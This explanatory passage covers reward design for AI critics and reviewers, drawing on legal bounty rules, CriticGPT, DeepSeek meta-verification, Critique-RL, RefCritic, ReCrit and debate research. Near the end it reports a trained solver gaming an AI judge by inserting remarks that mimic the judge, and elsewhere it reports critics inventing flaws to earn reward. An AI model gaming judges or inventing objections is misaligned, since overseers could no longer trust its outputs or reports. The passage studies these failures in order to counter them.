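The English rule makes the losing side pay the winner's legal fees even when the loser had a reasonable case. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is narrower and covers filings that should never have reached the court. Under the 1983 version, lawyers who signed a filing certified that they had made a reasonable inquiry and believed the filing had a basis in fact and law. A judge who found a violation had to impose a sanction, which could include the other side's legal fees.

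Lawyers soon complained of "satellite litigation", meaning disputes about sanctions on top of the original dispute. Litigants had an incentive to start these disputes because accusing the other side of making a baseless argument is itself an objection, and the prospect of recovering legal fees works like a bounty on it. By the break-even formula, an accusation that costs $2,000 to draft is worth making if it has more than a 5% chance of recovering $40,000 in fees.

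The 1993 version weakened that incentive. Judges may now decide not to impose a sanction, and any money normally goes to the court instead of the accuser. The accuser must also send the motion to the other side and wait 21 days before filing it. If the other side withdraws or corrects the disputed claim in that time, the accuser can't file it.

Justice Antonin Scalia dissented when the Supreme Court adopted the revision, arguing that it let lawyers file recklessly and then retreat without penalty. He cited a survey in which 80% of federal district judges said the 1983 rule had a positive effect overall and should stay as it was. Satellite litigation was a real problem, but most of the judges who dealt with it apparently thought the rule was worth having.

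A hospital could use the same kind of waiting period. When a critic objects that nobody backs up the old records, the AI system can point to step 6, and the critic can withdraw the objection before the officer reads it. Scalia's worry applies here too, because a critic who can withdraw for free may leave all the checking to the AI system. Keeping a small part of the deposit would discourage that.

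The 1993 rule also lets lawyers make a factual claim they can't yet support if they state that further investigation will probably support it. Likewise, a critic could report that step 14 might merge two patients' records and admit to not having checked whether a later step separates them. The officer could then send the question to a technician. Sanctions are harder to copy because someone neutral must judge whether the critic's inquiry was reasonable.

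### Informers who sue for the government

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company on the US government's behalf for defrauding the government. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit. If the suit succeeds, the person who sued typically receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B Fiscal Year 2025*.

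The statute has several safeguards against bad suits. The whistleblower files in secret and gives the government a written account of the evidence. The government then has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over. If it does, the whistleblower's share is normally 15% to 25%. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone for 25% to 30%, but may have to pay the defendant's legal fees if the claim proves clearly frivolous. The government can also ask the court to dismiss a suit over the whistleblower's objection. The statute also bars later whistleblowers from bringing a related suit on the same facts while the first is pending.

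Whistleblowers filed 1,297 of these suits in fiscal year 2025, up from the previous record of 980 a year earlier. The Justice Department reported more than $5.3 billion in settlements and judgments from new and older whistleblower suits. TAF Coalition, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers, reports in *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* that $2.29 billion of that came from cases the government had declined to join.

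The second figure may overstate how many good cases the government's screening misses, because a single unpaid verdict probably accounts for about 70% of the $2.29 billion. TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the year's total includes judgments still on appeal, such as a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson, in a case the government had declined to join.

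The right to continue alone could help correct a reviewer's mistakes. If the officer dismisses the fault in the order menu, the hospital could let the critic appeal to its chief pharmacist, with a higher bounty for success and a larger deposit at risk. Critics would then probably appeal when they were 95% sure but not when they were guessing.

The informer's share is much harder to adapt for critics of AI plans. A judgment or settlement puts a dollar figure on the fraud, and the whistleblower gets a percentage. The hospital receives no money when a critic prevents an allergy error, so it would have to estimate the harm avoided, and the critic would have a reason to argue for a high estimate.

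The scheme's legal future is uncertain. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that it violated the Constitution's rules on appointing government officers. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously vacated that ruling on 1 September 2026 but sent the case back to the lower court to consider two other constitutional arguments (Morgan Lewis, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions on FCA*, 2026). The appeals court held that whistleblowers are not officers because they hold no continuing position (Seyfarth, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions*, 2026).

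The court did not decide whether the government keeps enough control over these suits, as Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* points out. Three Supreme Court justices have encouraged challenges to the scheme, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions*. As of September, related cases were pending in two other appeals courts.

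### Tips to the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, pays whistleblowers for information but brings the cases itself. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), whistleblowers share 10% to 30% of the money collected if their original information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal year 2025. In fiscal year 2026, it made 65 awards worth more than $158 million (Smoak, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026).

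The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two sent over 14,000 in 2024 and, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, about 7,000 in 2023. Everyone else sent about 11,000 tips a year in 2023 and 2024, and about 15,000 in 2025.

Dividing the $60 million in awards by the 15,000 tips from everyone else gives $4,000 per tip. This is a rough guide, because awards usually go to tips from earlier years, and one large case can account for much of the money. But it may explain why someone would send a tip that is very unlikely to succeed.

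The SEC can permanently bar anyone who submits three or more frivolous claims for an award. Frivolous claims include those with no plausible link between the tip and the case. The SEC barred five people in 2025. However, the rule only counts claims for money, so someone could send thousands of useless tips without triggering it. The SEC may prefer this, since missing a fraud can do investors far more harm than spending time on a bad tip. The SEC still denied awards to 275 people in 2025, and Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) calculated that denials rose from about 58% of its award orders in 2022 to 75% in 2023.

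The $1 million minimum would be the easiest of these rules for a hospital to adapt, by paying only for flaws that change its decision. A bar on repeat offenders would also work if the hospital knew who its critics were and counted bad objections as well as bad claims for payment. But the hospital has to decide before the Saturday of the switch, while the SEC can investigate a tip for years and pays only after a final order, from money it has collected.

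### Objectors who want a payoff

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of a large group, such as everyone who bought a faulty product. A judge must approve any settlement, and members of the group can object that it is too small or that the lawyers are taking too much. Good objections help the whole group, but an objector who loses can appeal, which can delay payment to everyone, including the lawyers.

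Suppose a settlement gives the lawyers $25 million, and an objector's appeal would delay payment by a year. At 5% interest, the delay would cost them $1.25 million. They would gain by paying the objector $500,000 to drop the appeal, even if it had no chance of succeeding. The objector's reward depends on how much the delay would cost the lawyers, so the objector has no reason to look for a real flaw. Paying off an objector with a good argument does even more harm, because the judge may never rule on it.

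Since December 2018, Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has required a judge to approve any payment for dropping an objection or an appeal. Objectors must also state their grounds "with specificity". LexBlog notes that they no longer need permission to withdraw an objection without payment. California Attorney's Fees' *Class Action* reports that some commentators wanted to make objectors post a bond before appealing, but the rule-makers did not adopt the idea.

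Fitzpatrick (2020), in *Objector Blackmail Update*, argued that banning these payments outright would have been better. Fitzpatrick found that judges issued only six orders on whether to allow a payment in the rule's first sixteen months. They approved four payments and refused two, and their reasoning gave Fitzpatrick little confidence that they would be firm enough. Six orders are too few to judge the rule by, and they leave out anyone who decided not to object because a judge would see the payment.

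The same problem could arise at the hospital if an objection automatically stopped the plan. A software supplier that gets paid when the new system goes live would gain by paying a critic to withdraw. Without needing a court, the hospital could prohibit such payments, record the reason for every withdrawal, and let work continue on the steps that an objection doesn't affect.

Guidelines from George Washington University's law school say that a judge should consider whether an objection to a class-action settlement added value for the class before approving a payment to the objector's lawyer. If the settlement rises from $100 million to $110 million, the judge can see the gain. An officer can see that an objection changed an AI's plan, but may never learn whether the original would have worked just as well.

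## How does the training reward shape what an AI critic reports?

An AI critic picks up its habits during training, whereas bug hunters and lawyers decide how to behave after learning the payment rules. If the scoring rule rewards long lists of criticisms, every reviewer who later uses that critic will get long lists.

### Learning by imitation

One of the first AI critics learned without any reward. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) collected human-written criticisms and trained OpenAI's language models to imitate them. The models criticised short summaries of stories and articles. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

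People found about 50% more flaws in the summaries when they could see the model's critiques. They also caught the intended flaws in deliberately misleading summaries 50% more often.

The model had to produce a critique every time, even of a perfect summary. To deal with the false ones, the researchers also trained it to answer two yes-or-no questions: whether a summary contained a flaw, and whether a given critique was valid and helpful. They turned the probabilities that the model gave to each answer into a score:

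score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

A user could skip summaries that probably had no flaw and discard critiques that were probably unhelpful. With this kind of filter, a hospital could set a low threshold for objections about allergies and a high one for objections about training handouts, without retraining the critic.

However, the models seemed able to detect flaws that they didn't explain in their critiques. Larger models wrote better critiques, but Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap between detecting flaws in a summary and explaining them was narrowing. Imitation may be partly responsible, because it trains a model to write critiques like the ones people wrote, whether or not those cover everything the model can detect.

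### CriticGPT's planted bugs

OpenAI's next critic did learn from a reward. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code that ChatGPT had written.

The researchers first paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one as if they had just caught it in a review. They asked the contractors to choose bugs that an existing AI critic missed at least once in three tries, which the contractors could check by running the critic on the altered code.

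The contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by AI models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The rating form asked, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether each critique:

- mentioned the planted bug
- missed any clear and severe problem
- contained at least one nitpick
- contained at least one fake problem
- was concise
- was good overall, compared with the others.

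Next, the researchers trained a reward model, a second AI model that predicts how contractors would rank critiques overall. CriticGPT then wrote critiques, and training reinforced those that the reward model scored highly. The researchers told contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, so the penalty for a nitpick or a fake problem depended on how much it bothered the contractors rather than being a fixed deduction.

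Planting bugs made the ratings more reliable. Contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when the code was ordinary ChatGPT output with no known bug. Critics trained only on comparisons of unaltered code did much worse, and the researchers suspected this disagreement was the reason.

But CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Holmström and Milgrom's model similarly predicts that a worker paid for only one of two tasks will neglect the other. If developers trained a critic of hospital plans on faults like the one in step 31, which turns off the old system too early, the critic might stop mentioning problems such as tired nurses.

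### Choosing how long the list should be

With training alone, CriticGPT raised fewer false problems than ChatGPT but could also miss more real ones. The researchers therefore added Force Sampling Beam Search, a search that runs each time the critic writes a review.

A CriticGPT review consists of quoted passages of code, or highlights, each followed by a comment. The search forces the model to start a highlight and generates four possible continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces another highlight on each, and repeats this for four rounds, which produces 28 candidate reviews. It then picks the one with the highest value of

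reward model's score + length setting × number of highlights

The length setting adds a fixed bonus to a review's score for each highlight, so an extra comment is kept if it lowers the reward model's score by less than the bonus. Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to a review with two highlights and 0.7 to a longer review with four, because one of the longer review's comments looks doubtful. The short review wins by 1.2 to 1.1 if the length setting is 0.1, but the long one wins by 1.5 to 1.4 if the setting is 0.2.

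The researchers tried four settings, which produced averages of two, three, four and five highlights. Reviews with more highlights were more complete but also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. The researchers used the setting that averaged four as their standard and said they did not know which balance was best.

### What CriticGPT found

CriticGPT and an untrained ChatGPT critic both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human contractors did. McAleese and colleagues show the catch rates only in a chart. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, but they made fewer comments than the AI critics and sometimes did not know the software library involved.

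The raters preferred CriticGPT's review to a human's 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. This is probably a fairer comparison than the one on planted bugs, which resembled CriticGPT's training data. But the natural bugs were easier for people, since a person had already found each one.

The researchers also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments to edit. Raters preferred these joint reviews to those of unaided contractors 60% of the time, about as often as they preferred CriticGPT working alone. The joint reviews were much more complete than the unaided ones and contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own.

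The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a person had already rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor rechecked the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When contractors rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique, they rated only 6% that poorly. So the critic was useful, but about three in four of its objections would have been noise to someone who cared only about serious flaws.

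In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard programming problem, one of which was wrong. They could not run the code. An early version of the critic did not significantly improve their choices, apparently because it could not spot the bugs either.

These models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current critics. The method still shows how to measure invented problems separately from missed ones, and how to adjust the balance between them after training.

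### Right score, invented flaw

A critic can also earn its reward without finding any real flaws. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek encountered this problem when it trained an AI model to check mathematical proofs.

The checker, or verifier, reads a problem and a proposed proof. It lists any flaws and then gives the proof a score:

- 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous
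- 0.5 if the logic is sound overall but has minor errors or gaps
- 0 if the proof has a fatal error or a critical gap.

Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs in the same way. If s is the mathematician's score and s′ is the verifier's, the original reward was

R = R<sub>format</sub> × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the answer follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. The list of flaws does not affect the reward. Suppose that a proof deserves 0 because it divides by zero in line 12. A verifier that scores it 0 and complains about a perfectly sound step in line 4 earns 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, the same as a verifier that finds the real error.

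DeepSeek's solution was meta-verification, a second check of whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's reports, and the researchers used those grades to train another model, the meta-verifier. It gives a report 0 if every flaw in it is invented, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all the flaws are real. A report whose wording is inaccurate, or whose score doesn't match its flaws, also gets 0.5. The new reward is

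R = R<sub>format</sub> × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R<sub>meta</sub>

where R<sub>meta</sub> is the meta-verifier's grade. The verifier that complained about line 4 now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. The table shows what other reports on the same proof would earn.

| Verifier's report | Original reward | Reward with meta-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0, the real error | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, the real error and an invented one | 1 | 0.5 |
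| Score 0, only an invented error | 1 | 0 |
| Score 1, no errors | 0 | 0 |

The researchers multiplied the terms, so a verifier can't make up for an invented flaw with an accurate score. If they had averaged the terms instead, the complaint about line 4 would still earn 0.5.

After the verifier was trained with the new reward, the average quality of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were as accurate as before. If these averages come from grades of 0, 0.5 and 1, between 15% and 30% of reports were flawed before the training and between 4% and 8% after it. But the meta-verifier assigned the grades, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it, so some of the improvement could be in flawed reports that the meta-verifier wrongly grades as good. New grades from mathematicians would have been better evidence.

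The new reward strongly discourages guessing. Suppose the verifier has found the fatal error and a possible second flaw that is 90% likely to be real. Reporting the second flaw leaves the reward at 1 if the flaw is real and lowers it to 0.5 if it isn't. Since reporting it can't raise the reward, the break-even confidence for a second objection is 100%.

The meta-verifier also ignores flaws that the verifier missed. Its instructions count a report with no objections as reasonable even when the proof has obvious errors. Missing a flaw lowers the verifier's reward only if it leads to the wrong score. That is fine for grading proofs, because one fatal error is enough to fail a proof. But the hospital's plan has four real flaws, and a critic trained this way could report one, correctly reject the plan, and leave out the other three.

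### Labelling proofs automatically

DeepSeek made up for some of these omissions by asking the verifier many times. As its proof-writing model improved, the errors became subtler, and it took mathematicians longer to label new proofs for training. The researchers replaced them with this procedure:

1. The verifier writes n independent reports on a proof.
2. For each report that finds a flaw, the meta-verifier makes m separate assessments. The report counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
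3. If at least k valid reports give the lowest score that any report gave, the proof gets that score as its label. If no report contains a confirmed flaw, the proof gets 1. In any other case, the researchers discard the proof or send it to a mathematician.

Say n is 8 and k is 2, and three of the eight reports score a proof 0 while the other five find nothing wrong. If the meta-verifier confirms two of the three, the label is 0. If it confirms one, a mathematician may have to decide. If it confirms none, the proof counts as perfect.

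Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and the procedure relies on this. The hospital's chief operating officer might never notice that step 9 drops allergy entries, but could confirm it quickly once someone pointed it out. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that in spot checks the labels agreed well with experts' judgments. However, if all eight reports miss a flaw, the proof gets a perfect label, and the next verifier is trained to rate such proofs as sound.

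The same idea can reward a model for criticising its own work. When DeepSeek's proof-writing model assessed its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the verifier could easily find errors. The researchers then gave 76% of its reward for the proof and 24% for an accurate self-assessment, which had to pass the same checks as a verifier's report. A model that writes a worthless proof but identifies the real error earns 0.24, whereas one that rates the proof perfect earns nothing. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the reward still strongly favours fixing the error when the model can.

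### Judging a critique by what happens next

Another approach is to reward a critic when its advice helps. One model answers a question, the critic comments, the first model revises its answer, and the training program checks the revised answer against an answer key. An invented flaw should then earn less reward, because it is unlikely to lead to a better answer.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested three such rewards on mathematics problems. The first was 1 if the revised answer was right. The second was the change in correctness, so spoiling a right answer scored −1. The third, meant to encourage corrections, gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one but only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right.

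None of the three rewards worked well. Critics trained with either of the first two were too conservative and encouraged the answering model to keep its answers unchanged. Critics trained with the correction reward were too aggressive. They helped the model fix more of its wrong answers but also risked making it change correct ones.

A made-up example helps explain why. Suppose half of the original answers are right. When the critic labels answers "wrong", the answering model repairs 30% of the wrong ones and spoils 40% of the right ones. When the critic labels an answer "right", the answering model leaves it unchanged. A lazy critic labels every answer "right", an over-flagging critic labels every answer "wrong", and an accurate critic labels every answer correctly. The table gives each critic's average reward, including under three other rules that researchers have used.

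| Reward rule | Lazy | Over-flagging | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answer is right | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Change in correctness | 0 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Correction reward | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Critique-RL, final stage | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| RefCritic | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| ReCrit | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

An accurate critic earns the most reward under every rule, but a critic in training starts out inaccurate and shifts towards whatever earns slightly more. Under the correction reward, a critic that says "wrong" every time earns 84% as much as an accurate one. It beats a lazy critic as long as it spoils fewer than five right answers for each wrong one it repairs. Under the two rules that made real critics timid, it has to repair more answers than it spoils to beat the lazy critic.

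Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first stage, the critic gets 1 for correctly judging whether the original answer is right, and 0 otherwise. In the example, lazy and over-flagging critics both get 0.50, and an accurate critic gets 1. In the second stage, the critic gets 1 if the revised answer is right, plus 0.2 for a correct judgment. It is also penalized for drifting too far from the first-stage model.

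The new critic worked better than one that an earlier method had trained only on the results of revisions. On one set of competition problems, a small model answered 45.7% correctly on its own, 53.9% with the earlier critic's advice, and 58.4% with the new critic's. The new critic judged 85% of the original answers correctly, compared with 71% for the earlier one. In a test with a smaller model, removing the safeguards on judgment from the second stage lowered the critic's accuracy from 82.8% to 77.7%.

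The first stage can also teach a critic to find fault with everything. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), Yang, Guo and colleagues found that when most of the training solutions were wrong, their critic learned to call every solution wrong. If 80% are wrong, a critic that does this gets an average reward of 0.8 without assessing any of them. The researchers fixed this by training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Anyone who trains a critic on plans with planted flaws should likewise include plenty of sound plans, or the critic may learn to always report a flaw.

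### A bonus for useful advice

In *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), the critic earns a reward of 1 for correctly judging whether a solution is right. When it correctly judges a solution wrong, the answering model makes several revisions, and the critic earns a bonus equal to the fraction of them that are right.

The bonus tilts the critic towards objecting. If f is the share of revisions that succeed, a critic that thinks a solution is wrong with probability p expects p(1 + f) from objecting and 1 − p from approving. Objecting pays whenever

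p > 1/(2 + f)

Without the bonus, the break-even confidence is 50%. With it, the break-even falls to about 43% if 30% of revisions succeed, and to 33% if they all do. In the example, this is enough for over-flagging to earn more reward than laziness. But the bonus favors flagging only to a limited extent, because the critic still loses a full point each time it rejects a correct solution.

The researchers added the bonus because accurate judgments did not ensure useful advice. They first trained a critic by imitation, and it correctly judged 81% of solutions on a difficult mathematics contest, but its advice raised the answering model's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through bad reasoning or gave vague suggestions. Training the critic with the judgment reward alone raised the answering model's accuracy to 18.5%. Further training raised it to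 21.2% with the bonus and 19.6% without the bonus.

With a stronger model, adding the bonus changed accuracy little. The model reached 55.1% on the same contest with help from a critic trained on judgments alone, and 56.3% after the critic had extra training with the bonus. On the previous year's contest, accuracy fell slightly, from 73.5% to 72.8%. Tang and colleagues did not run the same extra training without the bonus for this model, so the effect of the bonus itself is unclear.

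The RefCritic reward still has a gap, because a critic that correctly rejects a solution for an invented reason gets the full point for judgment and loses only the bonus. DeepSeek's multiplied reward would give that critic zero.

### Teaching the planner to stand its ground

A false objection does no damage if the AI system that wrote the plan can recognise it and refuse to change anything. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained this side of the exchange. Their reward goes to the model that receives the criticism, and depends on its answers before and after:

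| Before | After | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |

Compared with keeping the original answer, giving up a right one lowers the reward by 1.6, and correcting a wrong one raises it by 1.1. If developers used the same rule to train a critic, objecting to everything would earn more than staying silent only if the critic corrected about three wrong answers for every two right ones it spoiled. In the example above, an over-flagging critic would therefore earn 0.10 and a lazy one 0.25.

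Feedback can make a model less accurate, which is the problem the researchers wanted to solve. When Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, received feedback on its answers to a set of biomedical questions, it went from wrong to right on 4.7% of the questions and from right to wrong on 7.0%.

The feedback in these experiments came from templates that challenged the answer, asked the model to check it, or agreed with it. It never contained a specific objection, so the model had to rely on its own reasoning. Xu and colleagues raised a smaller model's average post-feedback accuracy on three sets of science questions from 45.4% to 55.6%. Rewarding only the final answer hardly helped. When they raised the penalty for staying wrong from 0.1 to 0.4, the model corrected fewer wrong answers and changed more right answers to wrong ones.

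About a quarter of the improvement came from a separate model that cleaned up the final answers, but adding it also raised the share of all questions on which a right answer turned wrong, from 1.7% to 4.6%. The method hasn't been tested against a critic that makes a detailed and convincing false claim. A hospital's planning system would need to handle a critic that, for example, wrongly insists that the backup in step 6 doesn't cover the laboratory's files.

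### Code reviewers in daily use

All of these rewards need an answer key or an expert's grade, at least at the start. Once a critic is in use, its developers have to judge it by what people do with its comments. Code review offers the most evidence, because many companies now run an AI critic on every proposed software change.

OpenAI chose precision over recall for the reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that programmers stop using a tool that is slow or noisy. They accepted a modest loss of recall to prevent this. They want the reviewer to make comments with the highest value of

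P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If v is the cost of checking, a the cost of a false alarm and h the harm that a correct comment prevents, a comment is worth making when

p > (v + a)/(h + a)

This has the same form as the break-even rule for a critic who pays a deposit, with the cost of a false alarm in place of the deposit. Suppose that checking an objection costs the hospital $50, and a false alarm costs it another $50 because the officer then trusts the critic less. The critic should then report a flaw that would do $1,000 of harm if it is about 10% confident, and one that would do $10,000 of harm if it is about 1% confident. It should never report a flaw that would do less than $50 of harm, even if it is certain that the flaw is real.

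The right balance between catching errors and avoiding false alarms differs when no person reads the comments. OpenAI also uses automatic checks to score code while it trains its coding models, and there it prefers to catch as many errors as possible, even if that causes false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same critic to score code in training and to write comments for people. A coding model trained against an oversensitive critic may learn to write overcautious code.

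Precision and recall can improve together. OpenAI's code reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole code base and run programs than when it saw only the proposed change. Giving it more time to think mainly reduced false alarms. A critic of the hospital's plan might also improve in both precision and recall if it could look at the old database and try out the order menu.

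### Measuring whether comments were useful

Programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. The figure is 53% for code that people wrote and 46% for code that Codex wrote entirely. More than 80% of users' reactions to the comments are positive, though people who ignore a comment probably don't react to it.

Anthropic released a similar tool in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several AI agents search for bugs in parallel, then check the findings to remove false ones and rank the rest by severity. This resembles DeepSeek's meta-verification, except that the second check happens during each review, whether or not it also happens in training. Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect.

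The two companies counted different things, so that result is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 52.7%, even though it looks far better. OpenAI counts a comment as a failure if a programmer reads it and does nothing, while Anthropic counts it as a success because nobody marked it wrong. True but trivial comments would often fall into this group. OpenAI's measure can also be too generous, since programmers often have Codex make the change and may accept a pointless suggestion because that is quicker than disputing it.

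Neither figure shows how many bugs the reviewers missed. Anthropic's tool found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes of under 50 lines. The tool reported nothing on most small changes, which is reassuring because an over-flagging critic would have reported something. InfoQ (2026) adds that the share of Anthropic's code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the tool. The company now gets more criticism, but a noisier tool could have produced the same increase.

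Independent tests can measure recall, at least roughly. Vaughan (2026) describes a benchmark of 200 code changes with 1,505 comments that more than 80 senior engineers helped verify. OpenCodeReview, a tool with a conservative filter for invented comments, scored 25.1% on F<sub>1</sub>, which weights precision and recall equally. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, scored 11.6% with the same underlying model. So how developers organise a review can matter a great deal, even with the same model.

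Both scores are probably too low, because the benchmark counts a comment as correct only if it matches one on the engineers' list. In Zhang and colleagues' study, experts found more real issues each time they looked at the same code. A tool that reported such extra issues on this benchmark would lose points for them.

Companies could instead count the failures that a critic prevents. OpenAI published a customer story about Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. Brad Carter, who leads the Datadog team that adopted Codex for code review, values the incidents it prevents more than the time it saves. The story is marketing, but the measure suits a company that ships changes every day and can compare its incident rates before and after adopting a critic. A hospital that replaces its record system once a decade would have too few changes to make that comparison.

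## What if nobody can check whether an objection to a plan is real?

Every payment rule described so far needs someone to decide which objections are real. But many objections are forecasts, such as the warning that tired nurses will go back to paper. If the officer gives the nurses an extra week of training and the switch then goes smoothly, the training may have prevented the problem, or there may never have been one.

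If the officer pays for every objection that seems convincing, a critic can earn the money either by being right or by writing well. Training an AI critic on the same reward would reinforce both. To favour real flaws, the hospital needs some other evidence, because nobody can rule on whether an objection is real.

### Letting the planner answer back

In a debate, the AI system that wrote the plan can answer the critic in front of a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a format in which two AI agents answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

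The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best way to win. Irving and his co-authors say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

A judge can be much less capable than the debaters because a debate follows only the disputed part of an argument. Suppose the planner claims that step 9 copies every allergy entry in 1,048,576 patient records. The critic picks the half of the records where it says an entry was lost. The planner then defends its count for each half of that group, the critic picks again, and so on. After 20 halvings they are arguing about one record, which the officer can open.

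The paper also gives a mathematical version, in which the judge can check only simple claims. A judge who checks one agent's answer can solve problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. With perfect play, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, a class that is probably far larger and includes problems that would take an enormous number of steps to solve directly.

However, the debaters must eventually reach a claim that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. Similarly, a debate could establish how many nurses have finished their training or what happened at similar hospitals, but not what these nurses will do on the Saturday.

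A dishonest debater can also make an argument too tangled to refute. Suppose the planner supports its claim that the switch will finish by Monday with 100 time estimates, all of which must be right. The critic knows that such projects usually overrun but can't say which estimates are too low. If each estimate independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 37%. Yet a judge who checks one estimate will almost always find it sound.

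*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules for such cases. The critic gives a probability that each of the planner's claims is true. The planner must then pick one of those probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. If the planner has hidden a flaw so well that even the planner can't find it, the planner can't reliably tell which probability is wrong, and the critic wins on average.

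These rules also reject some correct arguments, because they require the conclusion to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities must not overturn it. The 100 estimates fail this test, because lowering each from 100% to 99% cuts the chance of finishing on time to 37%. The planner would need a more stable argument, such as one that includes spare hours. The way an earlier draft of the paper defined stability caused an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

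### Do debates help judges?

The newest evidence about human judges is mildly encouraging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known technologies, and about half of the judges started with a mistaken view. The share of judges who chose the right answer rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate. When a single AI advocate argued for either the right or the wrong answer, the share hardly changed, from 51% to 49%.

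Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so an officer could not rely on one such verdict. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence were more accurate, at 75%, but they made up only 28% of the total. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Rhetoric can sway judges towards either side. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon, length or logical fallacies, and did this equally often for the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect. On average, verdicts shifted 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the rewritten speeches. The study used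 only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training a critic to win debates would favour the same kind of speech.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so the critic gained from every rejection, whether or not the solution was wrong.

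Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting remarks written to look like the judge's own. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge.

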